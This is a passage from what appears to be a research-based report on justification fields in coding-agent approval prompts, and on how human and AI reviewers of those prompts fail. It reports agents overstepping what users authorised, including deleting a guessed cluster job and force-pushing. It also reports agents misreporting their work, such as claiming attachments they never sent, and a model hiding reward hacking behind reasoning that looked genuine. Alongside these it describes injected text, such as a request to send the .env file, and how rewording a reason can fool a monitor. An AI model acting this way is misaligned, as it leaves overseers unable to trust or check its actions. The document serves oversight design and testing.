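| "because I'm in a rush" | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason only restates the request, since everyone who asks to use a copier has to make copies. It worked as well as the real reason for small favors but had no effect for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to a favor when it comes with a reason, and that they consider the reason only when agreeing takes some effort.

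It isn't obvious whether an approval prompt counts as a small favor or a large one. Deleting a shared branch can have large consequences, but approving the deletion takes one click, and the harm may fall on a colleague a week later. If people examine a reason because the request takes effort to grant, a prompt is closer to a small favor, however dangerous the command is.

The experiment is too small to rely on, though. The difference between 60% and 93% is five people. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that across both sizes of favor the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. Gelman also quotes the summary of a 1985 paper by Folkes, whose further copier experiments did not reproduce the result. In one of them, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait"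 than when it was "because I feel really sick", which suggests that they were listening. Folkes used different wordings, so this wasn't an exact repeat. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

Irrational Labs, a behavioral science consultancy, describes a 2018 study by Heino and colleagues in which teenagers received daily text reminders to wear a motion sensor. Adding "Because your participation is precious" also made no reliable difference to how long they wore it.

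In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to choose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people given no explanation chose it, compared with four of the ten given empty explanations and four of the ten given real ones. Trust ratings were also similar for empty and real explanations.

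If explanations had no effect, a split as uneven as none against four would still occur about 9% of the time. The empty explanation also promised users "the best result" if they followed the recommendation, because the algorithm had calculated it. The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason. An agent's "This is the safest way to finish the task" would make the same kind of unsupported promise.

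Later experiments have had mixed results on whether poor explanations increase trust. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), an online experiment with 162 people, those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted an unreliable system significantly more than those who saw only its predictions. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reached a similar conclusion, stated in its title. But when Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, possibly because they were too long or complex.

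An empty reason can persuade some people in some settings, but nobody has shown that it reliably does so on an approval prompt. Common sense better supports a more modest worry that forcing the agent to write something could remove a useful warning. As *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarizes Langer's idea, people notice when an explanation is missing but may be satisfied by one without content. The antibiotic prompt kept that warning by letting the clinician leave the box empty and recording the omission.

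### Whether agents' explanations help people catch errors

Real explanations can mislead people too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent's software showed its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

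In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

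The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this in 39% of cases with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants did different tasks with each design, which may explain some of the difference. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. A justification that describes a sensible procedure could mislead reviewers in the same way, even if the agent carried out a step badly.

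Participants particularly liked seeing the assumptions. One preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other designs suggested unwarranted confidence. For the branch cleanup, this suggests using a field where the agent can write "I could not find a pull request for this branch" rather than one that asks only for a reason to proceed.

In the last study, participants used a new interface built around the checklist. They found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With 12 participants these estimates are rough, but they illustrate how a justification field can make reviewing quicker and more comfortable without making it more accurate. A team therefore shouldn't judge a field by asking reviewers whether it helps.

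*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes other research consistent with these findings. Seventeen developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb, and four engineers became less engaged as a task went on. These groups are also small, and none of this work measured how a reader's attention changes over thousands of justifications.

### A trial of justification quality

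No published trial seems to have varied only the quality of the justification over a long run of approvals. Anthropic's study covered a long run but did not vary the reasons, while Hossain and colleagues varied what reviewers saw but asked for only 12 decisions. Combining the two designs would answer the question directly.

Professional developers would work with a coding agent in a test environment and answer about 200 approval prompts over several days. Everyone would see the same commands, and nearly all would be safe. One would be dangerous in a way the command doesn't reveal, such as deleting the login-retry branch when it contains unmerged work. A justification would add little if the danger were obvious from the command. As in Anthropic's study, nothing harmful would run.

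| Group | Reasons for routine commands | Reason for the dangerous command |
|---|---|---|
| No field | None | None |
| Boilerplate | "Needed to complete the task." | "Needed to complete the task." |
| Informative | Specific and true | "I found no pull request that merged login-retry." |
| Informative, then false | Specific and true | "Pull request 412 merged login-retry." |

The boilerplate group follows a suggestion by Eiband and colleagues that studies compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Without the empty ones, researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the content of the text or only from its presence. The group that gets a false reason shows whether a long run of good justifications leads people to stop checking them.

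A random half of each group would see the dangerous command near the tenth prompt, and the other half would see it near the end. Each person would see only one dangerous command, because catching it could make them suspicious of everything that followed. The researchers would record whether people blocked it, how many safe commands they refused, how long they took, and whether they looked up the pull request.

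The number of people needed in each half-group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who block the dangerous command under two kinds of justification. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 5% of people block the command late in the run with boilerplate and 15% do with informative reasons, $n$ is about 140. Eight half-groups would then need about 1,120 people, only slightly more than Anthropic hired. Detecting an improvement from 5% to 10% would take about 430 people per half-group. Showing that the advantage of good reasons shrinks between the tenth prompt and the two-hundredth would also take a larger trial.

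If reviewers still do better with informative reasons than with boilerplate near the end, they are reading the reasons, and the extra tool calls that produce them are worthwhile. If all the groups do equally badly, the team should focus on sending reviewers fewer requests. If reviewers block fewer dangerous commands with boilerplate than with no field, removing the field would make the prompt safer.

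## Deciding whether an AI reviewer should read the agent's reasons

Unlike human reviewers, an AI reviewer doesn't seem to become careless with repetition. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, its reviewing model blocked about the same share of them however long the session had lasted. A model can also read every justification without slowing the work down much. But a false one could mislead it, so a designer has to decide whether to show the reviewer the agent's justifications. Anthropic withholds them from its reviewer, and OpenAI includes them.

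### What each reviewer reads

| Material | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes |
| The command awaiting a decision | Yes | Yes |
| The reason or description attached to it | No | Yes, for shell commands |
| The agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Results of earlier commands | No | Yes, the relevant ones |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
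| Other facts | Some, supplied by software | Read-only checks, which the reviewer rarely makes |

Anthropic designed its reviewer, which it calls a classifier, to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, the project's file of standing instructions, but not the agent's file searches and other read-only lookups.

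OpenAI relies on a warning instead. *Add guardian approval MVP*, the change that first added the reviewer to Codex in March 2026, instructs the reviewer to treat the session's history and the planned action as "untrusted evidence", and to become more cautious when part of the history is missing.

In an early version of the code, a slot labeled "justification" could hold either the agent's stated reason or a notice from the software that the sandbox had stopped the command. Cunningham soon separated the two, so the reviewer can tell the agent's account from the software's. Only requests to run a shell command have the slot, so requests to edit files, reach a network address or use a connected service come without a justification.

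A sample session in the Codex code shows what the reviewer gains and risks by reading the agent's reasons. The user asks the agent to check whether a repository is public and to push a documentation fix if needed. The agent looks up the repository and gets the result "repo visibility: public". It then asks to push, with the justification "Need to push the reviewed docs fix to the repo remote."

Most of that sentence restates the command. The only new claim is that someone reviewed the fix, and nothing else in the sample supports it. The sample's made-up verdict approves the push and refers to "the reviewed branch". The programmers were testing the layout of the request and probably gave the wording little thought, but a real reviewer could also repeat an agent's unsupported claim as fact.

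Anthropic's classifier would never receive the word "reviewed", but it wouldn't receive the result of the lookup either. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes almost the same situation. The classifier normally treats a repository as private, and command output showing that it is public doesn't reach the classifier, so the user may have to specify that the repository is public.

### The case for hiding reasons

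The classifier's mistakes are a good argument for keeping persuasive text away from it. Anthropic examined dangerous actions the classifier had let through and found that it had usually recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR", and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. A reviewer that already reads too much into the user's words could easily accept an agent's assurance that the user approved something earlier.

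A justification can also carry an attacker's message. Anthropic withholds command results from the reviewer mainly because hostile instructions tend to arrive in them, through a file or web page that the agent reads. But an agent that believes such an instruction may repeat it in its own words, for example "The setup guide requires sending the .env file to this address for validation." (A .env file often contains passwords.) Without that sentence, the reviewer sees a command the user never requested that sends secrets to an outside address.

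Text that isn't evidence can change a model's judgment too. For instance, language models that grade answers often favor longer ones, even when they are no better. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, describes a study by Kudum and colleagues in which AI reviewers estimated the chance that a code change would fail. Telling them the consequences of a mistake moved their estimates by up to 9.6 percentage points, although the code and the evidence stayed the same. The researchers varied what they told the reviewer, not what an agent wrote, but an agent can also mention consequences, for example by writing that a release will be late if the push has to wait.

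### The case for showing them

Reasons are most useful when a command contains a value that the user never mentioned. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent asks to cancel job abc123. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a query or made it up. In a case adapted from the company's incident log, an agent had searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An honest justification, such as "No job matched exactly, and abc123 has the closest name," would have revealed the guess, but only to a reviewer that reads the agent's reasons.

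The missing information also leads to unnecessary refusals. Anthropic's classifier blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the command refers to the folder by a variable whose value came only from an earlier result. The agent can try again with the folder's full path written into the command. This is a neat solution because the classifier does read the command.

A reviewer can judge an agent's reasons more easily when it also sees the results of earlier commands. OpenAI's reviewer can compare "Pull request 412 merged login-retry" with the output of the agent's lookup, or look up the pull request itself. A reviewer that gets the reason without the results can only decide whether to believe it. A team that shows its reviewer justifications should probably show it the results too, and accept that instructions planted in those results can reach the reviewer.

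Software can often supply the same facts without relying on the agent. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs its own check for such work and tells the classifier the result. Users can also write a hook that adds a note for the classifier to a command's result. For login-retry, the note could record whether a pull request had merged the branch.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of context helps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether a repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.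 Anthropic also gave the classifier new rules for handling data, so the added information may not explain the whole improvement.

### Error rates of the two systems

Anthropic tried different inputs for its classifier on a set of real overeager actions, which went beyond what the user had authorized.

| What the classifier read | Result |
|---|---|
| Commands only | Fewest misses, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for |
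| Commands and the user's messages | The version Anthropic chose |
| Commands, the user's messages, the agent's messages and results | Worse than the chosen version |

Anthropic suggests that a shorter history is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. But it added the agent's messages and the results at the same time, so either could have caused the decline. It doesn't say how large the decline was, or whether the longer version included the descriptions attached to commands. The effect of a justification alone is therefore unknown.

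A test made up only of dangerous actions can also make withholding information from the reviewer look better than it is, since a reviewer that blocked everything would miss nothing. Anthropic's classifier shows the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Its first stage, a fast filter, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the filter flags, cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

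Trębacz and colleagues report lower miss rates for OpenAI's reviewer, but on different tests.

| Type of test | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | Missed 17% of 52 real ones | Missed 9.7% of synthetic ones |
| Attacks | Missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |
| Ordinary work | Blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls | Refused 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox |

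These figures aren't enough to rank the designs. The 17% represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected its cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, while OpenAI's cases were synthetic and may have been easier or harder to recognize. OpenAI's 0.7% also covers only selected types of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, though the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious.

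The false alarm rates are also hard to compare. OpenAI measured its 0.9% rate on requests that users had approved, and since people approve nearly everything, some of the refusals counted as false alarms may have been correct. Both companies have updated their reviewers since then.

Trębacz and colleagues found that testers could mislead Auto-review into approving commands without the user's permission. They don't say whether the justification misled it.

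Anthropic later paid Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test both products on the same 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of the difference came from the agents, so the result is not strong support for hiding reasons from the reviewer. With no reviewer, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. They succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, and Auto-review cut that rate by about 70%.

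### Running the same reviewer with and without the field

A team can test whether its own reviewer should read the agent's reasons by replaying old requests that it knows to be safe or dangerous. The reviewer sees each request in two versions, one with the justification and one without. The model, its instructions and the rest of the history stay the same. Because a model can give different answers to the same request, the team should run each version several times and use the majority verdict.

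Deleting the justification field may leave the agent's reasons elsewhere in what the reviewer reads. In the March version of Codex, the history included the contents of earlier tool calls, so earlier justifications could appear there. The agent may also have given the same reason in a message. In the sample session, it had just told the user that the repository was public and that it needed approval to push the fix, so deleting the justification alone would change little. A team may want one comparison that removes only the field and another that removes everything the agent wrote.

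Whoever labels the requests as safe or dangerous should not read the justifications first. Otherwise a persuasive reason could influence both the label and the reviewer, much as stated reasons influenced judgments of appropriateness in the studies of medical overrides.

Real dangerous requests will be scarce, and only requests where the justification changes the verdict help to show its effect. Even if every change went the same way, the team would need six of them, more than a tenth of Anthropic's 52 actions, for a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. The team can create more dangerous requests by altering real sessions, for example by adding unmerged work to login-retry so that a harmless deletion becomes harmful.

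Some of the altered requests should have a false but plausible justification, because a log of mostly honest reasons won't test the main danger. Others could give "Needed to complete the task" as the justification, as in the proposed trial with human reviewers, to show whether an empty reason gets requests approved.

Suppose the comparison gives these invented results.

| Result | Without the justification | With the justification |
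|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests missed, out of 200 | 30 | 40 |
| Safe requests blocked, out of 2,000 | 24 | 10 |

If the reviewer missed 14 dangerous requests only with the justification and 4 only without it, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The justifications probably do mislead this reviewer, but they also spare users some false alarms. Showing them is worthwhile if

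$$(1-d)\,\Delta f \times c > d\,\Delta m \times h$$

where $d$ is the share of real requests that are dangerous, $\Delta f$ is the fall in the false alarm rate, $c$ is the cost of one false alarm, $\Delta m$ is the rise in the miss rate and $h$ is the harm from one missed action.

Here the false alarm rate falls by 0.7 percentage points and the miss rate rises by 5 points. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, showing the justifications prevents about 140 false alarms for each additional dangerous action the reviewer misses. Anthropic says a false alarm leads to a single retry. If a retry takes a minute, this team should show the justifications only if a typical missed action would take less than about two hours and 20 minutes to repair.

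The team could also let a justification count only against an action. The reviewer would first decide without seeing the justification, then read it only if it was about to allow the request. The reviewer could still catch an agent that admitted to guessing, but a persuasive reason couldn't overturn a block. Typed claims follow a similar rule, since an agent can't use one to gain permission. This two-step review would add a second check for most requests, and it wouldn't reduce false alarms.

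A replay can't show how an agent responds to a refusal. OpenAI's reviewer returns its rationale to the agent, along with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Anthropic says that in most Claude Code sessions the agent now receives only the words "Blocked by classifier". An agent that knows why the reviewer refused can write a better reason for the same command. A team whose reviewer reads justifications should therefore also search its live logs for commands that the reviewer denied and then approved when only the justification had changed.

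## Testing whether the field still informs, and repairing it

A denied command that gets through because the agent reworded its reason is an obvious sign of trouble. A field can also fail less visibly, by filling up with fluent entries that give reviewers no useful information. Five tests can detect this. In order of increasing effort, a team can count the entries, match them to their actions, measure the information they add, audit the promises in them, and plant bad reasons to see whether reviewers notice. The first four test what the agent wrote, and the last tests the reviewers.

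A bad result on a quick test is usually enough to act on, but passing doesn't show that the field is still informative, because quick tests miss the more convincing kinds of bad entry.

| Kind of entry | Counting | Matching | Added information | Follow-through audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank or stock phrase | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| Restatement | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed |
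| Promise not kept | Missed | Missed | Usually missed | Found |
| Specific but false | Missed | Missed | Found, if someone has checked the facts | Found only where the log contradicts it |

### Counting the entries

A short program can count the blanks, the one-word entries and the most common phrases. It should count distinct entries twice, once as written and once with names, numbers and file paths replaced by placeholders. "Delete the login-retry branch" and "Delete the search-cache branch" are two entries in the first count and one in the second. If 10,000 entries include 9,000 distinct ones as written but only 40 with placeholders, the agent is filling in about 40 templates. Templated entries can still be informative, as "Pull request 412 merged login-retry" is.

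When the entries fall into categories, entropy measures how evenly the agent or doctor uses them:

$$H(J) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $J$ is the justification and $p_i$ is the share of entries in category $i$. The result is zero bits if every entry falls in the same category and 3.58 bits if twelve categories are equally common. The twelve categories in the Riyadh table from Alsaidan and colleagues give about 1.93 bits, roughly the same as four equally common categories.

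Even 1.93 bits overstates how much a reviewer can learn from the entries. More than half of it (1.05 bits) comes from "Physician approved override" and "No overridden reason selected", which make up 81% of the entries and contain nothing about the patient. Entropy measures how varied the entries are, even if the phrases are empty. An agent that chose at random among twelve stock phrases would score the full 3.58 bits. Entropy is therefore only an upper limit on what a reviewer could learn, so a low figure shows that the entries can't be very informative, but a high one is little evidence that they are.

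A team can measure repetition in free text with a compression program such as gzip, which shrinks a file by storing repeated strings only once. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, and it is higher when the text is more repetitive. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that this ratio is quick to compute and closely tracks most other measures of repeated wording. The ratio also rises with the length of the text, so ratios for texts of different lengths aren't comparable. The paper's crude solution was to cut every text to the length of the shortest. To catch boilerplate that the agent has reworded, a team can compress the part-of-speech labels used by Shaib and colleagues instead of the words.

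Varied wording doesn't prove that the entries are informative. In the sample examined by *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), machine-written text was less repetitive than human text, compressing to 58.7% of its original size compared with 54.1%. The compression ratio is most useful for comparing a field with itself from month to month, using the same number of entries of the same length.

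### Matching entries to their actions

In a matching test, a person or model reads one justification and picks the action it belongs to from four candidates. All four should be the same type of action, such as branch deletions from the same week, because almost any justification would distinguish a branch deletion from a package installation.

By guessing, the judge would be right 25% of the time, or about 50 times in 200. Suppose the judge gets 64 right, which is 32%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 39%, so the result is probably better than chance, but only just. If the judge recognized a share $k$ of the entries and guessed the rest, then

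$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.32$$

and $k$ is about 9%. The other 91% of the justifications could have belonged to any of the four actions.

A high score is harder to interpret because a restatement such as "Remove the login-retry branch from the remote server" passes this test easily. Researchers had the same problem when they scored explanations by how well they helped a model predict an answer. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", with the answer "refrigerator". The sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" only combines the question and answer, but two earlier scoring methods rated such sentences quite highly. *RORA* (2024) also warns that a bad explanation can score very well by repeating the answer.

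If every word that a justification shares with its command were hidden, the judge could only guess which command a restatement belonged to. But this would also hide the branch name in "Pull request 412 merged login-retry", and the judge could then match that entry only by looking up the pull request. So a low score after hiding the words shows that the judge had relied on them, but doesn't show that the entries were empty.

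### Measuring the information an entry adds

To separate a restatement from a real reason, a team has to measure what the justification adds once the reader knows the action. Let $A$ be the action, $J$ the justification and $Y$ the answer to a question the reviewer cares about, such as whether the user authorized the action. The added information is

$$I(J;Y \mid A) = H(Y \mid A) - H(Y \mid A, J)$$

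The first term on the right is the reader's uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing the action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after also reading the justification. Someone has to establish $Y$ without reading the justifications, for example by asking the users.

Suppose a team checks 1,000 similar actions and finds that 100 were unauthorized. Some justifications cite a valid ticket, meaning a real work request that covers the action.

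| Justification | Authorized | Unauthorized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a valid ticket | 840 | 10 | 850 |
| Does not | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Because the actions are alike, a reader who sees only the action knows just that one in ten is unauthorized. The uncertainty is

$$-(0.1 \log_2 0.1 + 0.9 \log_2 0.9) = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

The same formula gives 0.092 bits for the 850 actions with a ticket and 0.971 bits for the 150 without one. Weighting the two groups by size gives

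$$0.85 \times 0.092 + 0.15 \times 0.971 = 0.224 \text{ bits}$$

The justifications remove 0.245 of the 0.469 bits of uncertainty, just over half. If the agent had written "Needed to complete the task" for all 1,000 actions, the reader could not use the justifications to separate the 100 unauthorized actions from the rest, and the uncertainty would still be 0.469 bits. Justifications that only restated the action would add nothing either, because the reader already knows the action.

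The result depends heavily on the tickets being valid. Suppose the agent invents ticket numbers for 60 of the 90 unauthorized actions that had none, and the reader can't look them up. Now 910 justifications cite a ticket, and 70 of those actions are unauthorized. The uncertainty falls only to 0.439 bits, so the field adds 0.03 bits, about an eighth of what it added before. A reviewer who blocked every action without a ticket would stop only 30 of the 100 unauthorized actions, down from 90, and would still block 60 authorized ones.

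*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the information the reasoning adds about the monitor's question. The paper defines $I$ as the information added when the prompt is already known, but the same bound holds if the action is known instead. If $I$ is zero, the entries can't help anyone answer the question. The bound is loose. In the ticket example, $I$ is 0.170 in natural units (nats), which would allow a gain of up to 58 percentage points, but the best yes-or-no guesses improve by three points, from 900 correct to 930.

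Anwar and colleagues also assume that what the monitor is meant to detect depends only on the prompt and the output. If so, the reasoning would add nothing for a monitor that had both and evaluated them perfectly. By the same logic, a justification field can inform a reviewer only when the answer to the reviewer's question depends on something the reviewer can't see or would struggle to work out. This is worth checking before collecting any data.

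Most justifications don't sort neatly into two groups. A team can instead ask a reader for the probability that an action was authorized, first from the action alone and then with the justification. The score for each entry is

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{probability given to the true answer after reading}}{\text{probability given to the true answer before reading}}$$

Suppose an entry raises the reader's confidence that the action was authorized from 90% to 98%. If the action was authorized, the entry scores 0.12 bits. If it wasn't, the entry scores −2.3 bits, because the probability the reader gave to the truth fell from 10% to 2%. One such misleading entry cancels out about 19 mildly helpful ones. A negative average means that this reader would be better off without the field.

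Chen and colleagues use a similar score, with trained models as the readers and a restatement as the baseline. But their score tests whether an explanation supports the answer it came with, so a good argument for a wrong answer can still score above zero. Copying the method unchanged would reward the agent for defending whatever it did, so the true answer in the formula has to come from the independent check.

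In a small sample, random entries can look informative. If an agent chose at random from twelve equally common reasons for 100 of the actions above, the reasons would seem to add about 0.1 bits. To find out how much of a result is noise, the team can shuffle the justifications among actions of the same type and recalculate the score, repeating both steps several hundred times. If the real score is no higher than most of the shuffled scores, the result doesn't show that the field adds information.

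### Auditing what the agent promised

Slight and colleagues found that doctors kept only 35.5% of their promises to monitor patients, and their audit is a good model for auditing agents. The researchers wrote down what would count as keeping each kind of promise, and when a doctor had given two reasons, they checked both.

An agent's promises are easier to audit because the log records its later actions. If the agent wrote that it would send the team a commit ID before deleting login-retry, the rule might require a message to the team with the correct ID before the deletion. Software could keep a list of open promises and report any still open when the session ends.

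The audit should rely on tool calls and their results, not on the agent's account of them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent told to email a new employee the staff handbook. The email mentioned an attached handbook, but the tool call had no attachment. A model acting as judge flagged the discrepancy. In another run, an agent claimed to see a reservation page without taking the snapshot that would have shown it, then added two flights to a real calendar.

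A careless audit can also flag an agent wrongly. In the poker study by Wang, a simple program extracted the agent's decision from its free text, and the result differed from the actual move 26.4% of the time for one model and 22% for another. When the agents had to state their decision on a separate labeled line, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The program had often picked the wrong option from sentences that mentioned several, such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger". Promises should therefore go in a separate field, or a person should read a sample of the ones that software marks as broken.

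An agent can do well on this audit by promising very little. For example, the promise "I will report the result" is easy to keep but gives a reviewer no reason to allow the action.

### Planting bad reasons for reviewers to catch

Even an informative entry is useless if the reviewer doesn't read it. Airport baggage screening has a similar problem, since officers look at X-ray images all day and hardly ever see a bomb. Many airports use software that adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. Officers get feedback on each one, and those who miss too many have to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

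A team can test an approval queue by taking a real request and replacing its justification with one from a similar request. A reviewer might see a command to delete the branch login-retry with the reason "Pull request 388 merged search-cache." Anyone who reads the reason should notice that it names a different branch. The software holds the command whatever the reviewer decides. The test should use a request where the reason matters, because a reviewer who recognizes a harmless command may sensibly approve it without reading further. A button for reporting a mismatched reason would distinguish reviewers who noticed the mismatch and didn't mind from those who never read the reason.

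Planted test cases have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where officers caught 88% of the fake weapons inserted into X-ray images of bags. Fifty-one officers rated 600 of the images, and 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers may therefore have caught some of the weapons by noticing that the images were fake. Swapping reasons between real requests avoids most of this problem, though a reviewer may still learn that mismatches are usually tests.

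*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends putting known-bad items among the requests sent for approval and tracking how many of those items reviewers catch, how long reviewers spend on each request and how many requests they approve per hour. Review times are easy to collect and can reveal a reviewer who approves requests in under a second, but a long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer was reading.

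Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any visible failure, and they were often highly confident when they missed one. They resolved 27.8% of these defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, which suggests that people can improve quickly with practice. Frequent plants may therefore make reviewers more alert, which is good for safety, but the catch rate will then overstate how well they would do without the plants.

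Testing only the approval queue leaves out every action that never reaches it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. It proposes planting flaws across all agent activity and measuring the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Suppose a team plants 100 flaws, the AI monitors pass 30 to a person, and the person catches 24. The person catches 80% of the flaws they see, but the system as a whole catches only 24% unless something else stops some of the other 70.

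Testing an AI reviewer requires planting both justifications that belong to a different action and false ones that plausibly fit. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. When the explanation came from a different question, all 14 became more likely to reject the answer. When it plausibly supported the answer, they rejected only 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4% with no explanation. A reviewer that rejects mismatched justifications can therefore still accept a plausible false one. These models judged answers about medical images and charts, and the size of the effect could differ for a reviewer approving commands.

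The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because they also accepted more of the correct answers. On average, the explanations made them more willing to accept any answer, without clearly changing how well they could tell right from wrong. A team that tracked only accuracy would have missed this, so teams should separately report how many bad requests get approved and how many good ones get blocked.

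### How many entries to check, and how often

To estimate a share, such as the proportion of promises kept, to within a margin $e$ at 95% confidence, a team needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

entries, where $p$ is a first guess at the share. Alsaidan and colleagues got their guess from a pilot. They drew 100 alerts, could open the records for 92 and judged 59% of those overrides appropriate. With a margin of 5.5 percentage points, the formula gives the 307 overrides they went on to examine. Without a pilot, $p = 0.5$ is the safe choice, and it requires 385 entries for a margin of five points or 97 for ten.

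Twenty entries are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to compare two models. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), two older models each fluently justified a plainly wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and a third did so in 19. The confidence interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 58% to 92%, so the results don't show which model was worst.

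The sample should include a fixed number of entries for each type of action, or the most routine type will fill most of it. Two people should independently judge at least some of the same entries. The Riyadh pharmacists were trained and had written criteria, but they still disagreed fairly often about whether overrides were appropriate. Their agreement was 0.71 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

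A team should rerun the matching and information tests whenever the model or its instructions change, and can run the counts every week because they take almost no effort. With 200 entries each time, two matching scores around 30% have to differ by about nine points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. If the judge is a model, the team should also have it score the same 200 old entries each time, because any change in those scores comes from the judge rather than the agent.

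Charts can show when something changed but rarely why. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues plotted how often each alert appeared and looked for points where the trend changed and the frequency at least doubled. Of the eleven most overridden alerts, eight were steady and three had risen sharply, including the one that surged around the end of universal masking. The researchers learned from interviews that bedside nurses thought this alert concerned someone else's job, and that many of the nurses were new. They recommended sending the alert silently to the infection control staff but did not report whether this helped. A team that sees a jump in stock phrases should likewise ask the people who maintain the agent's instructions why it happened before changing the field.

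These test scores should not be used as a training target. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model on hard mathematics problems with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number as correct. A second model read the reasoning and lowered the reward if it detected signs of the trick. The small model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while still answering with a negative number. Adding a reward for reasoning that was informative about the answer reduced the problem. But that reward might encourage restatements in a justification field, because the best predictor of a command is a description of it. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could in theory copy the answer, but they didn't see this happen.

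### Matching the repair to the result

| What the tests find | Repair | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
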